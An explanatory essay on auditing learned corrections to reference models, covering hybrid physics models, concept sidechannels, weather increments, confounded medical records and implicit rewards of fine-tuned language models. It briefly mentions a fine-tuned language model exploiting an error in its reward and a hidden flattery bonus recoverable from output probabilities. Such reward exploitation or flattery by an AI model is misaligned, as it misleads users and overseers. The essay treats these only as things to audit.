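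where β and γ are weights and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by P gives the best linear approximation of each signal from the inputs, and I − P keeps what that approximation leaves over. In the y = 2x example, the projection deletes the network's 0.5x, so training has to raise the readable slope to 2.

The division is now unique, but it is a convention. Suppose the truth is y = 2x + x², and the data contain the cases x = 1, 2 and 3. The best multiple of x for approximating x² on these cases is 2.57x, so the readable coefficient becomes 4.57 and the network fits only the remainders, −1.57, −1.14 and 1.29. Different cases would give a different coefficient. For the simple machine, the projection would give a unique but wrong efficiency, the least-squares slope, which is 0.565 for efforts between 0.1 and 4. This matters less for a scorecard, whose points summarize the lender's customers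 and have no true physical value.

Projecting during training also has practical drawbacks, as *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) describes. Training converges more slowly. If the inputs outnumber the cases, a linear formula can reproduce any signal, so nothing is left over and the network's contribution is zero. The same happens if the inputs outnumber the cases in each training batch, even when the full data set is large. Predictions for one case can also depend on which other cases are in the batch.

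Rügamer's remedy is to train without the constraint and project once at the end. This moves the linear part of the network's output into the coefficients and leaves the remainder in the network, without changing any prediction. An auditor could do the same with a frozen scorecard by regressing the correction on the scorecard's inputs. This would split the correction into a list of changes to the scorecard's points, which the lender can read, and a remainder of curves and interactions.

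Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, apply the projection to credit. Their model adds a logistic regression and a projected neural network on the log-odds scale. Because the two parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up, and the *explained variability ratio* is the readable part's share of the total. Medina-Olivares and colleagues also count how often the readable part alone would classify a customer differently from the full model. A third measure checks the signs of the coefficients. It moves one input in the direction that its coefficient marks as riskier, and counts the customers whose full score falls instead of rising. They tested the model on eight public data sets, including these five:

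| Data set | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, full model | Readable share of variation | Decisions that differ | Wrong direction, worst input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Loan | 0.589 | 0.597 | 0.98 | 0.5% | 5% |
| South German Credit | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.96 | 3.0% | 16% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.75 | 0.0% | 43% |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.53 | 8.4% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.850 | 0.40 | 3.4% | 22% |

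For Thomas Loan, the coefficients are nearly enough to explain the model. For Taiwan they are just as well defined, but the coefficient of the worst input gives the wrong direction of effect for almost half of the clients. Medina-Olivares and colleagues conclude that identifiability is necessary but not sufficient for interpretation. The share of changed decisions can also be falsely reassuring. The cut-off is a predicted default probability of 50 per cent, and only 4 per cent of UK Credit applicants default, so both versions probably put almost everyone on the same side of it.

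The credit model can include a fairness penalty, which reduces differences between the score distributions of two groups. The network then learns from both the outcomes and the penalty. In a simulation with curves and interactions, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 increased the wrong-direction rate for the worst input from 4 to 42 per cent. An auditor who attributed the whole correction to errors in the logistic regression would mistake the penalty's effect for some of that error.

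### Penalising the size of the correction

Penalising the correction's size settles the y = 2x case in favour of 2x, which needs no correction. Many hybrid models of physical systems rely on such a penalty, but the smallest correction isn't necessarily the true one. For the simple machine, penalising the mean square of δ would lead back to 0.565, because least squares finds the slope that leaves the smallest remainder.

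*On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such restraints work. A hybrid generative model reproduces recordings of a system from a few hidden quantities. Some are parameters of a known equation, and a neural network uses the others to supply the physics that the equation leaves out. In one test, the known equation described an ideal pendulum, but the real one also had damping and a periodic push. The damping and push together had three parameters, which varied from system to system.

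Ye and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that restrain the neural part. All three fit the training recordings about equally well, with mean squared errors between 0.027 and 0.052. When the methods predicted the same pendulum from a new starting position, the errors of the two earlier ones rose to 1.74 and 2.37, while the new method's error was 0.069. The new method did better because the hidden quantities inside its neural part matched the true damping and push more closely, with a correlation of 0.99 compared with 0.59 and 0.79 for the earlier methods. A good fit to the training recordings was therefore no evidence that the correction had captured the missing physics.

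Ye and colleagues give the neural part several recordings from the same system so that it can infer what the recordings have in common. They prove that the hidden quantities become identifiable if the training data cover enough distinct systems. With three missing parameters, each described by two statistics, the theorem requires 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 systems. In the experiment, the correlation passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off from eight.

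In the theorem, the hidden quantities are identifiable only up to a linear mixture. A single number inside the network could combine damping with the strength of the push, and someone would still have to separate and name the two. The method also requires information about which recordings belong together. For videos of a real double pendulum, Ye and colleagues grouped each clip with the seven before it, and their method again predicted far better than the other two.

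### Training in two stages

Another way to stop the correction from modelling what the reference could explain is to learn the reference's parameters before adding the correction. In *APIC*, Venkataramanan, Vemuri and Denzler (2026) first train a network on simulated data to infer the parameters from a few observations. They know the correct parameters for these data, and the reference omits nothing from them. They then add a discrepancy network and train both networks on observations of the real system. They penalise the squared discrepancy and include some simulated cases in this training so that the first network's outputs still represent the reference's parameters.

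They tested this on springs. The simulator assumes that a spring oscillates forever, as sin(ωt), with a frequency ω that differs from spring to spring. The "real" springs, which were also simulated, lose energy and follow sin(ωt)·exp(−0.15ωt). These are the average absolute errors over 200 test springs:

| Method | Error in motion | Error in discrepancy | Error in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy–O'Hagan with a Gaussian process | 0.017 | 0.760 | 2.957 |
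| APIC | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.081 |

The two methods reproduce the motion almost equally well, but the classical one gets the frequency badly wrong and its discrepancy compensates for the error. The true frequencies were spread evenly between 3 and 8, so guessing 5.5 every time would have given an average error of 1.25, less than half the classical method's.

The spring test may make APIC look better than it is. This form of damping shrinks the swings without changing when the spring passes through its resting position, so a network trained on undamped springs could still infer the frequency from that timing. In a predator–prey model, where the missing effect changes the course of the populations, APIC's advantage was smaller, with a parameter error of 0.059 against 0.163. According to Venkataramanan and colleagues, the method requires a simulator that training can differentiate through, plenty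 of simulated data, and a suitable form for the discrepancy. It also needs many related systems that share the same kind of failing, whereas an auditor may have only one.

### A residual beside a concept-based classifier

The same problem arises in image classifiers whose readable part consists of named concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts features such as whiskers and a tail, then uses only those to decide that the picture shows a cat. People can follow this, but the list of concepts is rarely complete, which lowers accuracy. Developers therefore often add a *sidechannel*, also called a residual, which carries extra information from the image directly to the final decision. Training usually fits the concept part and the sidechannel together, and nothing prevents the sidechannel from carrying information that the concepts could have supplied.

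Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its sidechannel. They replace the sidechannel's signal with one that doesn't depend on the image, and count how often the prediction stays the same. This proportion is the *sidechannel independence score*. They give a 95 per cent interval of 58 to 62 per cent for a score of 60 per cent on 1,000 images, but the inequality they cite gives about 56 to 64. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their sidechannels. Penalising differences between predictions with and without the sidechannel reduced this reliance, but could lower accuracy.

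A score can be low even when the list of concepts is complete. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is positive if exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label, but no weighted sum of them can express the rule, so a model with a linear final layer has to use its sidechannel. An auditor might look for a third concept when the problem is the formula that combines the first two.

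*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes *task leakage*, in which the model's estimate of a concept contains more information about the final label than the true concept does. For instance, a score for "whiskers" might also encode the shape of the ears. Switching off the sidechannel would not remove that information.

A more direct test is to correct a concept by hand and see whether the prediction improves. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this with chest X-rays, using findings from radiologists' reports as the concepts. In models that added a concept layer to an already trained network, supplying the correct findings helped slightly, did nothing or made the predictions worse, with or without a residual. One cause, according to Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) in *Residual Stochastic Concept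 Bottleneck Models*, is that correcting a concept often leaves the residual unchanged. If a doctor changes "fluid in the lungs" from absent to present, the residual may still contain signals that go with clear lungs.

Marcou and colleagues therefore model the concepts and the residual with one joint Gaussian distribution, which makes the overlap between them explicit but does not remove it. When someone corrects a concept, the residual changes by the amount implied by the learned correlation between the two. On several benchmarks with incomplete concepts, this improved accuracy while manual corrections remained effective.

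Deleting the residual is the simplest way to make the readable part responsible for everything. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tests this in a language model that splits its internal signal into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. Without the residual, the concepts' share of the signal was 100 per cent by construction, so the figure was no evidence of a better decomposition. The model scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, compared with 0.36 with the residual. The developers kept the residual.

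### Weather models and their increments

In weather forecasting, the reference is fixed from the start, so the correction cannot take over its role. Several times a day, a forecasting centre compares the model's latest forecast with new observations and moves the forecast part of the way towards them. The result is the *analysis*, from which the next forecast starts, and the change from forecast to analysis is the *analysis increment*. If the model always runs too warm, the increments will tend to be negative. Forecasters have long used average increments to diagnose model error, and several groups now train neural networks to predict them. Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, works out mathematically what they measure.

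Take one temperature, and suppose the model adds 1 degree too much at every step. Let 80 per cent of any error in the starting point survive to the next forecast, and let the analysis move the forecast halfway to the observation. The errors accumulate until the forecast is 1.67 degrees too warm. The analysis halves this to 0.83, of which 0.67 survives, and the model adds another 1. The average increment is therefore −0.83. This is neither the model's error per step, which is 1, nor the error of its forecasts. In general, for a constant error b at each step,

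average increment = −KHb*, with b* = (I − M(I − KH))⁻¹b,

where M describes how the state evolves, H which parts of it the instruments measure, and K how far the analysis moves towards the observations. The accumulated error is b*.

Subtracting 0.83 from each forecast leaves an error of 0.17 per step. Running the system again gives an average increment of −0.14, and subtracting a further 0.14 from each forecast leaves 0.03. Bach proves that repeating this removes all the bias visible in the observations. But if the instruments measure only the sum of two temperatures, a model that has one a degree too high and the other a degree too low will match every reading. For linear systems with a constant error, no method can detect such an offset from the observations alone. In a test with four variables and two instruments, each measuring a sum, the visible bias fell to the level of sampling noise,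 while the total bias levelled off at about 0.39.

The increments can still be nonzero for variables that no instrument measures, because the analysis spreads each adjustment across variables using assumed correlations between their errors. A correction to such a variable therefore partly reflects those assumptions.

Many model errors depend on the weather. If a model is a degree too warm in summer and a degree too cold in winter, its increments nearly cancel over the year. Bach shows that when the error depends on the state, correcting the model with the average increment can increase the visible bias, and repeating the correction may make the bias grow without limit. Averaging separately by season or weather regime works better, provided that conditions change slowly compared with the time an old error takes to fade, which was about five cycles in Bach's linear test.

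A neural network trained on individual increments learns a correction for each state, but with the same distortions. It learns the model's error as accumulated over the recent past and as the instruments measure it. If the dynamics are nonlinear, it also learns the adjustments that the analysis would make on average even to a perfect model. Bach tested this on a standard toy model of the atmosphere with 20 variables, measuring every other one. The first network's correction closely matched the predicted filtered error and differed visibly from the true model error. After three rounds of retraining, the correction was closer to the true error, and the bias of the analysis in the measured variables had fallen about fivefold.

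These results assume that the instruments are right on average. Suppose instead that the temperature model is perfect and the thermometer reads 1 degree too high. In the same one-variable system, the average increment settles at about +0.17, and a network trained on the increments would learn to warm a model that has no error. MEDIDA, which derives equations from the gaps between short forecasts and observed states, is vulnerable to the same kind of error. Repeating the correction makes the forecasts worse, because the corrections stop only when the forecasts agree with the thermometer and are therefore 1 degree too warm.

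## When does a correction improve the score for the wrong reason?

If a network learned to correct a sound weather model using readings from a faulty thermometer, it would still pass the usual test, because the held-out readings come from the same thermometer. Testing on held-out data protects against fitting noise, but not against a flaw that the training and test data share. A fine-tuned language model can exploit an error in its reward in much the same way. With recorded outcomes, the flaw often comes from how people treated the cases, filled in missing values or answered the questions.

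### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A weaker method that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

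Those models did not correct a reference, but a correction trained on the same records would go wrong in the same way. Suppose a severity rule correctly gives asthmatic patients a 20 per cent risk of death if they go home. Suppose also that intensive care cuts the risk to 7 per cent, that 90 per cent of them receive it, and that the rest do no better than they would at home. The recorded death rate is then

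0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 20% = 8.3%.

A learner trained on these outcomes will subtract 11.7 percentage points from the rule's prediction. Held-out records also average 8.3 per cent, so the measured error falls. But a hospital that used the corrected rule to choose outpatients would send home people whose risk at home is 20 per cent.

An insurer might still prefer the corrected rule, because it wants to know how many of these patients will die under usual care. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. The same correction can therefore be sound for predicting deaths but spurious for deciding treatment.

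The records cover 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent died. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20 per cent after adjustment for the other recorded factors. This would reduce a predicted risk of 11 per cent to about 9. A history of chest pain lowered the odds by more than 30 per cent, and chronic lung disease by 18 per cent. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not noticed the chest pain or lung disease pattern. Its researchers knew how to repair the asthma problem, but they rejected the neural networks because they could not tell what else needed repair.

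Treatment can also distort a correction to a trusted score. In APACHE II, a standard severity score for intensive care, risk rises with creatinine, a blood marker of kidney trouble. In recent hospital records, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death peaked at moderately high creatinine, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and then fell. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL, which suggests that treatment caused the fall. A correction learned from these records would lower APACHE II's predicted risk for the patients with the highest creatinine.

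In *Identifying early-measured variables associated with APACHE IVa providing incorrect in-hospital mortality predictions*, Feng and Dubin (2021) trained models to predict the errors of APACHE IVa, a later version of the score. Across 89,322 patients, APACHE IVa predicted a death rate of 11.96 per cent, and 9.91 per cent died. Feng and Dubin point out that treatment may have prevented some of the predicted deaths, so a patient's survival despite a high score does not necessarily mean the score missed something. A low score might also lead staff to intervene less, and so contribute to a death that the score failed to predict.

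### Values that nobody measured

Doctors often skip a test when they expect a normal result. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, examined what happens when an analyst replaces the missing results with the average of the recorded ones. Their example is the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. A ratio near 1,000 is healthy, and risk should fall as the ratio rises. In one set of intensive-care records, 60 per cent of patients had no recorded ratio, mostly because they seemed well, and the average, 323.6, was entered for each of them.

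An explainable boosting machine trained on these data showed a sudden dip in risk at about 323. The dip improves the score because most patients recorded at that value are healthy people whose ratio nobody measured. But a patient with a true ratio of 323 has impaired lungs and would get the same low prediction. If a reference model correctly rated such patients as high-risk, a learned correction would wrongly lower their predicted risk. Redrawing the curve would not help, because both groups have the same input value. Chen and colleagues recommend a separate code for missing values.

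The pneumonia records did have such a code, but it caused a different problem. For 91 per cent of patients the heart rate was missing and appeared as zero, and no patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The model interpolated across this range from dangerously low to dangerously high rates, so it would give a patient with a recorded normal heart rate about 30 per cent higher odds of death than the same patient with no recorded rate. The test data contain the same gap, so no accuracy score could reveal the error. Earlier users of the data had not noticed it.

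Chen and colleagues also built a detector that looks for an unusually sharp bend in a curve at the average value. It flagged 4 of 13 continuous inputs, including one whose spike they had missed by eye. The effects of more sophisticated methods for filling in missing values can be harder to catch. Two popular methods gave the unmeasured patients P/F ratios well below the healthy range. This lowered the predicted risk for sick patients over a wide range of values without leaving a single obvious spike.

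### Choices by people who were guessing

Outcomes can be poor labels for what a researcher wants to study. One example is choices13k, a collection of online choices between more than 13,000 pairs of gambles. Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on it that predicted choices better than any theory by human researchers. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such networks also predict choices in smaller laboratory experiments. The table gives the mean squared error in the predicted share of choices, multiplied by 100. BEAST is a psychological theory that simulates how people estimate the value of gambles.

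| Model | Laboratory test set | Online test set |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same, with guessing and noise added | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Network trained on online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| The same, pretrained on BEAST's predictions | 1.38 | 1.00 |

The online networks predicted new online problems well, so they had not simply overfitted, but both did worse than BEAST on the laboratory choices. That comparison favours BEAST somewhat, because its developers had tuned it on laboratory data.

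Thomas and colleagues traced much of the difference to problems in which one gamble is better by any reasonable standard, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible amount. In the laboratory, the share of people choosing the better gamble was between 84 and 100 per cent in nearly all such problems. Online, it ranged from 62 to 97 per cent. They could reproduce much of this by assuming that 27.6 per cent of online participants guessed and that the others chose less consistently, with their log-odds multiplied by 0.62. If 95 per cent of laboratory participants prefer a gamble, multiplying the log-odds lowers this to 86 per cent, and mixing in the guessers gives

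0.724 × 86% + 0.276 × 50% = 76%.

With those two numbers, the laboratory network's error on the online test set fell from 2.77 to 1.53. Thomas and colleagues estimated both from the online training data, but they looked for noise because the two networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better than the other. They had also applied SHAP to the difference between the two networks' predictions, but its attributions did not straightforwardly identify these features.

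This matters for theories of choice because researchers compare them with such networks to find out whether a theory lacks some feature, as Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths describe in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*. On the online data, BEAST's error exceeds the best network's by 1.53. Some of that difference is probably due to random guessing, which a theory of how attentive people choose should not predict. Thomas and colleagues did not add the same noise to BEAST to find out how much. Scientific regret minimization would not filter out the guessing either, because its flexible model learns it too.

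The laboratory data may be flawed too. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that laboratory participants also often ignore instructions, and the experiments differed in pay and in the number of repeated trials. The failure to transfer shows that the network learned something specific to the online experiment, but it doesn't establish which group better represents how people choose.

### Useful inputs that carry no information

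A correction can also improve the score for a good reason that the auditor misreads. Let y be the quantity to predict and d an unrelated disturbance, and suppose the inputs are x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d. On its own, x₂ contains no information about y, but x₁ − x₂ equals y, so x₂ helps only by removing the disturbance from x₁. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) call such an input a *suppressor* in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*.

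*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives an example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure differs by age. A model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high, so the paper treats age as a suppressor. An auditor who saw a large age term in a correction might wrongly report that the reference overlooks an effect of age on the disease.

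Residuals can suggest the same mistake. Let y and d have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reference be 0.5x₁, the best prediction from x₁ alone. Its residual is

y − 0.5(y + d) = 0.5y − 0.5d.

This residual is correlated with x₂, even though y is not. The ideal correction, 0.5x₁ − x₂, reduces the mean squared error from 0.5 to 0, so correcting the reference does require x₂. The auditor would be wrong to infer that x₂ is related to y.

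For linear models, the remedy is to score each input by its covariance with the prediction, divided by the prediction's variance. Here x₂ scores zero, because d is unrelated to y. Clark and colleagues extended this score to additive models such as the explainable boosting machine. Applying it to predictions of hospital deaths, they found suppressors, and also inputs whose effect in the model ran opposite to their own association with death. An auditor has to compute the score from the final prediction, because computing it from the correction alone would give x₂ a score of −1 and make the suppressor look informative again.

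This remedy would not have caught the asthma problem. Asthma really was associated with survival in the records, so it would count as informative.

### Corrections outside their training conditions

A correction may be right about every case it learned from and still fail in use, because using it can create new kinds of case. In *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to push a coarse-grid climate model towards a more detailed simulation. At each step the network adjusts the state of the atmosphere, and the model's physics starts the next step from the adjusted state. Small errors can therefore carry the model into conditions absent from the training data, where the network's next adjustment may be worse.

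Their remedy is a detector that switches the correction off for any column of air that looks unfamiliar:

rate of change = physics + η × correction,

where η is 1 for a familiar column and 0 for an unfamiliar one. The table gives the errors of year-long runs.

| Run | Temperature (K) | Rain and snow (mm/day) | Water in the air (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Correcting temperature and humidity | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
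| Correcting winds too (crashed after 38 days) | 2.43 | 3.39 | 5.33 |
| The same, with the best detector | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

The best run used the correction in only about half of the columns. A cruder detector, which accepted anything within the range of the training values, prevented the crash but gave a temperature error of 5.15 K. An auditor therefore has to check which of the correction's values are supported by training cases. In unfamiliar conditions, a large adjustment may reflect only how the network happens to extrapolate, and the uncorrected reference may be more reliable.

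### What outside checks can rule out

**A second population or site** can expose a quirk of one dataset, as the laboratory experiments did for the online choices, but not a practice that both places share. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals in 23 American states, and the asthma pattern was still misleading. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found 22 per cent lower odds of death among those with asthma. COVID-19 is a different disease, and the association may have a different explanation, which finding it again does not reveal.

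Failure at a second site is also ambiguous. To catch 90 per cent of deaths, the model in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* had to flag 37 of every 100 patients in its original hospital data, but 75 of every 100 in a database from other hospitals. The patients, care or record-keeping may have differed, so the pattern could still have been real where the model learned it.

More detailed records sometimes help more than additional hospitals. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that, among critically ill patients with sepsis, those with stable asthma had 43 per cent lower odds of dying in intensive care than those without asthma. Those having an acute attack had about four times the odds, although this estimate is imprecise. A yes/no entry for asthma would have hidden this difference.

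**A new experiment** gives the strongest evidence, because the researcher decides who receives what. Randomly assigning asthmatic patients to intensive care or to their homes would separate the danger of asthma from the benefit of treatment, but it would be unethical. Experiments on choice are easier to run, and researchers can add attention checks to identify participants who are guessing. But a new experiment can have the same flaw as the original. Peterson and colleagues tested their networks on participants from a second online platform, and the test did not reveal that people behaved differently online than in the laboratory.

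**A different source of labels** can expose recording errors, as invoices net of tax would in the pipe example. For pneumonia, a second register of deaths would match the first, because the hospitals had recorded the deaths correctly. The researchers lacked the outcome each patient would have had without intensive care, which no register contains.

**Removing the suspect input** and retraining shows how much the score depends on that input, given the others, but not why it helps. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that a related check, shuffling an input's values and measuring how much the error rises, also assigns importance to suppressors. In the example above, shuffling x₂ would raise the error from 0 to 2. Removing an input is also not a reliable fix. Without the asthma entry, a learner could pick up part of the same pattern from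 wheezing or chronic lung disease, also in the records. Even if it did not, it would treat asthmatic patients as having average risk, when their untreated risk is much higher.

**Review by a domain expert** caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors knew. Experts are more likely to miss an error that sounds plausible, and they may mistake a true discovery for an error. They also cannot always supply the right value. Caruana and colleagues suggest redrawing the asthma term so that it raises risk, but the records contain too little data on untreated asthmatic patients to determine by how much.

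Lengerich and colleagues automated part of this review by searching risk curves for sudden jumps and for peaks followed by a fall. These shapes often appear where doctors start treatment at a round number. The search can also flag places with few patients, and it cannot flag asthma, because a yes/no input has no curve. They used treatment records to test whether treatment explained some of the shapes, and say that prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause.

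### Can reading the correction ever be enough?

Records may show that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often either because asthma protects them or because it endangers them and doctors respond with intensive care. If the records are the same in both cases, any learner will produce the same correction. More records of the same kind or a more readable correction would not help an auditor tell which explanation is true. Reading the correction therefore cannot establish that the reference was wrong about the risk of sending someone with asthma home.

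If the insurer wants only to predict deaths under the same care, it doesn't need to know why the correction works. Fresh records from the same hospitals can show that it works. This evidence also comes from outside the correction, but it no longer applies once the hospitals change how they treat patients.

Reading the correction is still a good way to decide which evidence to collect. A dip in risk at exactly the average P/F ratio suggests that missing values were filled in with the average, and counting the missing entries to check this takes minutes. The asthma term suggests an effect of treatment, which is much harder to check if nobody recorded who received it.

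## What does a fine-tuned model's shift in output probabilities reveal?

If a language model was fine-tuned with a KL penalty and training ran to completion, an auditor can calculate the reward from the output probabilities of the fine-tuned model and its reference, up to an added constant that depends on the prompt. But this gives only one number for each answer, the sum of the intended and undisclosed parts of the reward.

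### From reward to probabilities and back

Take one prompt. Let p(y) be the reference's probability for answer y, q(y) the fine-tuned model's probability, r(y) the reward, and b the weight of the KL penalty. Training looks for the q that maximises

average of r(y) − b × average of log(q(y)/p(y)),

where both averages are over answers drawn from q. The second average is the KL divergence, which the penalty multiplies by b. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the solution step by step. Dividing by −b turns the task into minimising the average of

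log(q(y)/p(y)) − r(y)/b.

Let Z be the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/b) over all possible answers. Dividing each of these products by Z gives numbers that add up to one, so they form a probability distribution, q*. The quantity to minimise is then the average of log(q(y)/q*(y)), minus log Z. That average is the KL divergence between q and q*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. Since log Z does not depend on q, the best choice is q = q*, or

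q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

b × log(q(y)/p(y)) = r(y) − b × log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so differences in b times the log-ratio equal differences in reward. Here is an example with two answers and b = 0.5:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward/b) | 0.80 | 1.48 |
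| New probability | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Log-ratio | −0.82 | 1.18 |
| b × log-ratio | −0.41 | 0.59 |

The numbers in the last row are both 0.41 below the true rewards, but the gap between them matches the true gap of 1. Rewards of 5 and 6 would have produced the same ratios in the third row and the same values in every row after it, so the auditor cannot determine the rewards' absolute level. An auditor who does not know b cannot determine their scale either. The raw log-ratio gap is 2, which would imply a reward gap of 0.2 if b were 0.1.

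Now suppose the second answer flatters the user, and the reward includes an undisclosed bonus of 0.4 for flattery. Training ends at probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, and the gap is 1.4. The auditor cannot tell whether the reward was 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for flattery, or 1.4 for good spelling. Comparing many pairs of answers that differ only in flattery would isolate the 0.4. The auditor would still need a record of the training's purpose to find out whether the developer intended the flattery bonus.

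Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call b times the log-ratio an *implicit reward* and use it to train models without a separate reward model. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the chance that a person prefers one answer to another as 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward. With a gap of 1, people choose the higher-reward answer 73 per cent of the time. Because the constant cancels out of the gap, direct preference optimization (DPO) can replace the rewards with b times the log-ratios and adjust the language model until it predicts people's choices. If the people choosing like flattery enough to prefer the second answer 80 per cent of the time, the gap becomes 1.4, without anyone having to write down a bonus for flattery.

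A bonus may even come from the model used to build the reward. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the reward model keeps some of the original's biases. They compared ten reward models on prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. Of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest. An auditor who traced such a bias to the reward might therefore not find its cause in the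 preference data.

### Any two models imply a reward

Christian and colleagues point out that the formula works for any pair of models that assign probabilities to the same answers. They treated a small Gemma model as the reference and a small Llama model as its fine-tuned version. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the implied reward was highest for "Freedom", and only a pair of asterisks used for formatting scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried.

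Nobody fine-tuned Gemma into Llama, so an implicit reward computed from the two models was never a training objective. An implicit reward therefore describes how two models differ, and a high value is not by itself evidence that anyone trained for it. To infer that, the auditor needs to know the model's history, including whether training used a KL penalty.

Christian and colleagues also had to deal with words that neither model would ever use. Suppose a meaningless string rises in probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion. Its log-ratio is 6.9, far above the second answer's 1.18 in the table, although nobody will ever see the string. Their remedy is to weight the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

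score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The string's score is then about 0.000000003, and the second answer's is 0.50. In a test on a version of Gemma fine-tuned to favour ten words connected with authority, the score recovered those words better than the other measures tried. However, a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts also scores close to zero because of the weighting, so an auditor could miss it.

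### When the log-ratio misstates the reward

In practice, training usually stops before the optimum. If it stopped in the two-answer example when both probabilities had reached 0.5, the gap would be 0.69 instead of 1, which gives the right order of the answers but is too small. Comparing gap sizes across prompts is also risky, because training may have come closer to the optimum on some prompts than on others.

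Some models cannot represent the reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO then produces the closest implicit reward the model can represent, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. Two developers could therefore get different implicit rewards if they asked the same people about the same answers in different proportions. The implicit reward may reverse some preferences, and the fine-tuned model can have a lower average reward than its reference.

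Rare answers cause another problem. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the language model writes, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never receive a score. The model still has a log-ratio for that answer, but the number is a side effect of training on other answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, describe a design that limits this. A frozen language model proposes several candidates for the next word, and a smaller model chooses among them, so that

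final probability ∝ frozen model's probability × small model's probability.

An auditor could read the correction from the small model without subtracting anything, and the correction could not introduce a word that the frozen model never proposes. Liu, Liu and their co-authors wanted better answers and training that needs fewer computing resources, and they did not test the design for auditing. In their preference experiments, they also fine-tuned the large model on the preferred answers before freezing it, so the small model does not contain what the large model learned in that step.

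DPO can have large side effects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that DPO widens the margin between the preferred and rejected answers but often lowers the probability of both. The lost probability has to go to other answers. Suppose the reference model gives 0.5 to the preferred answer, 0.3 to the rejected one and 0.2 to a third that nobody rated, and training changes these to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The margin between the preferred and rejected answers has widened, as intended. But the third answer now has the highest log-ratio, 0.92, and an auditor might mistake it for the answer that training was meant to favour.

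DPO's link to reward training also depends on the reference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two are equivalent only if, for every pair in the data,

log p(preferred) − log p(rejected) > −(reward gap)/b.

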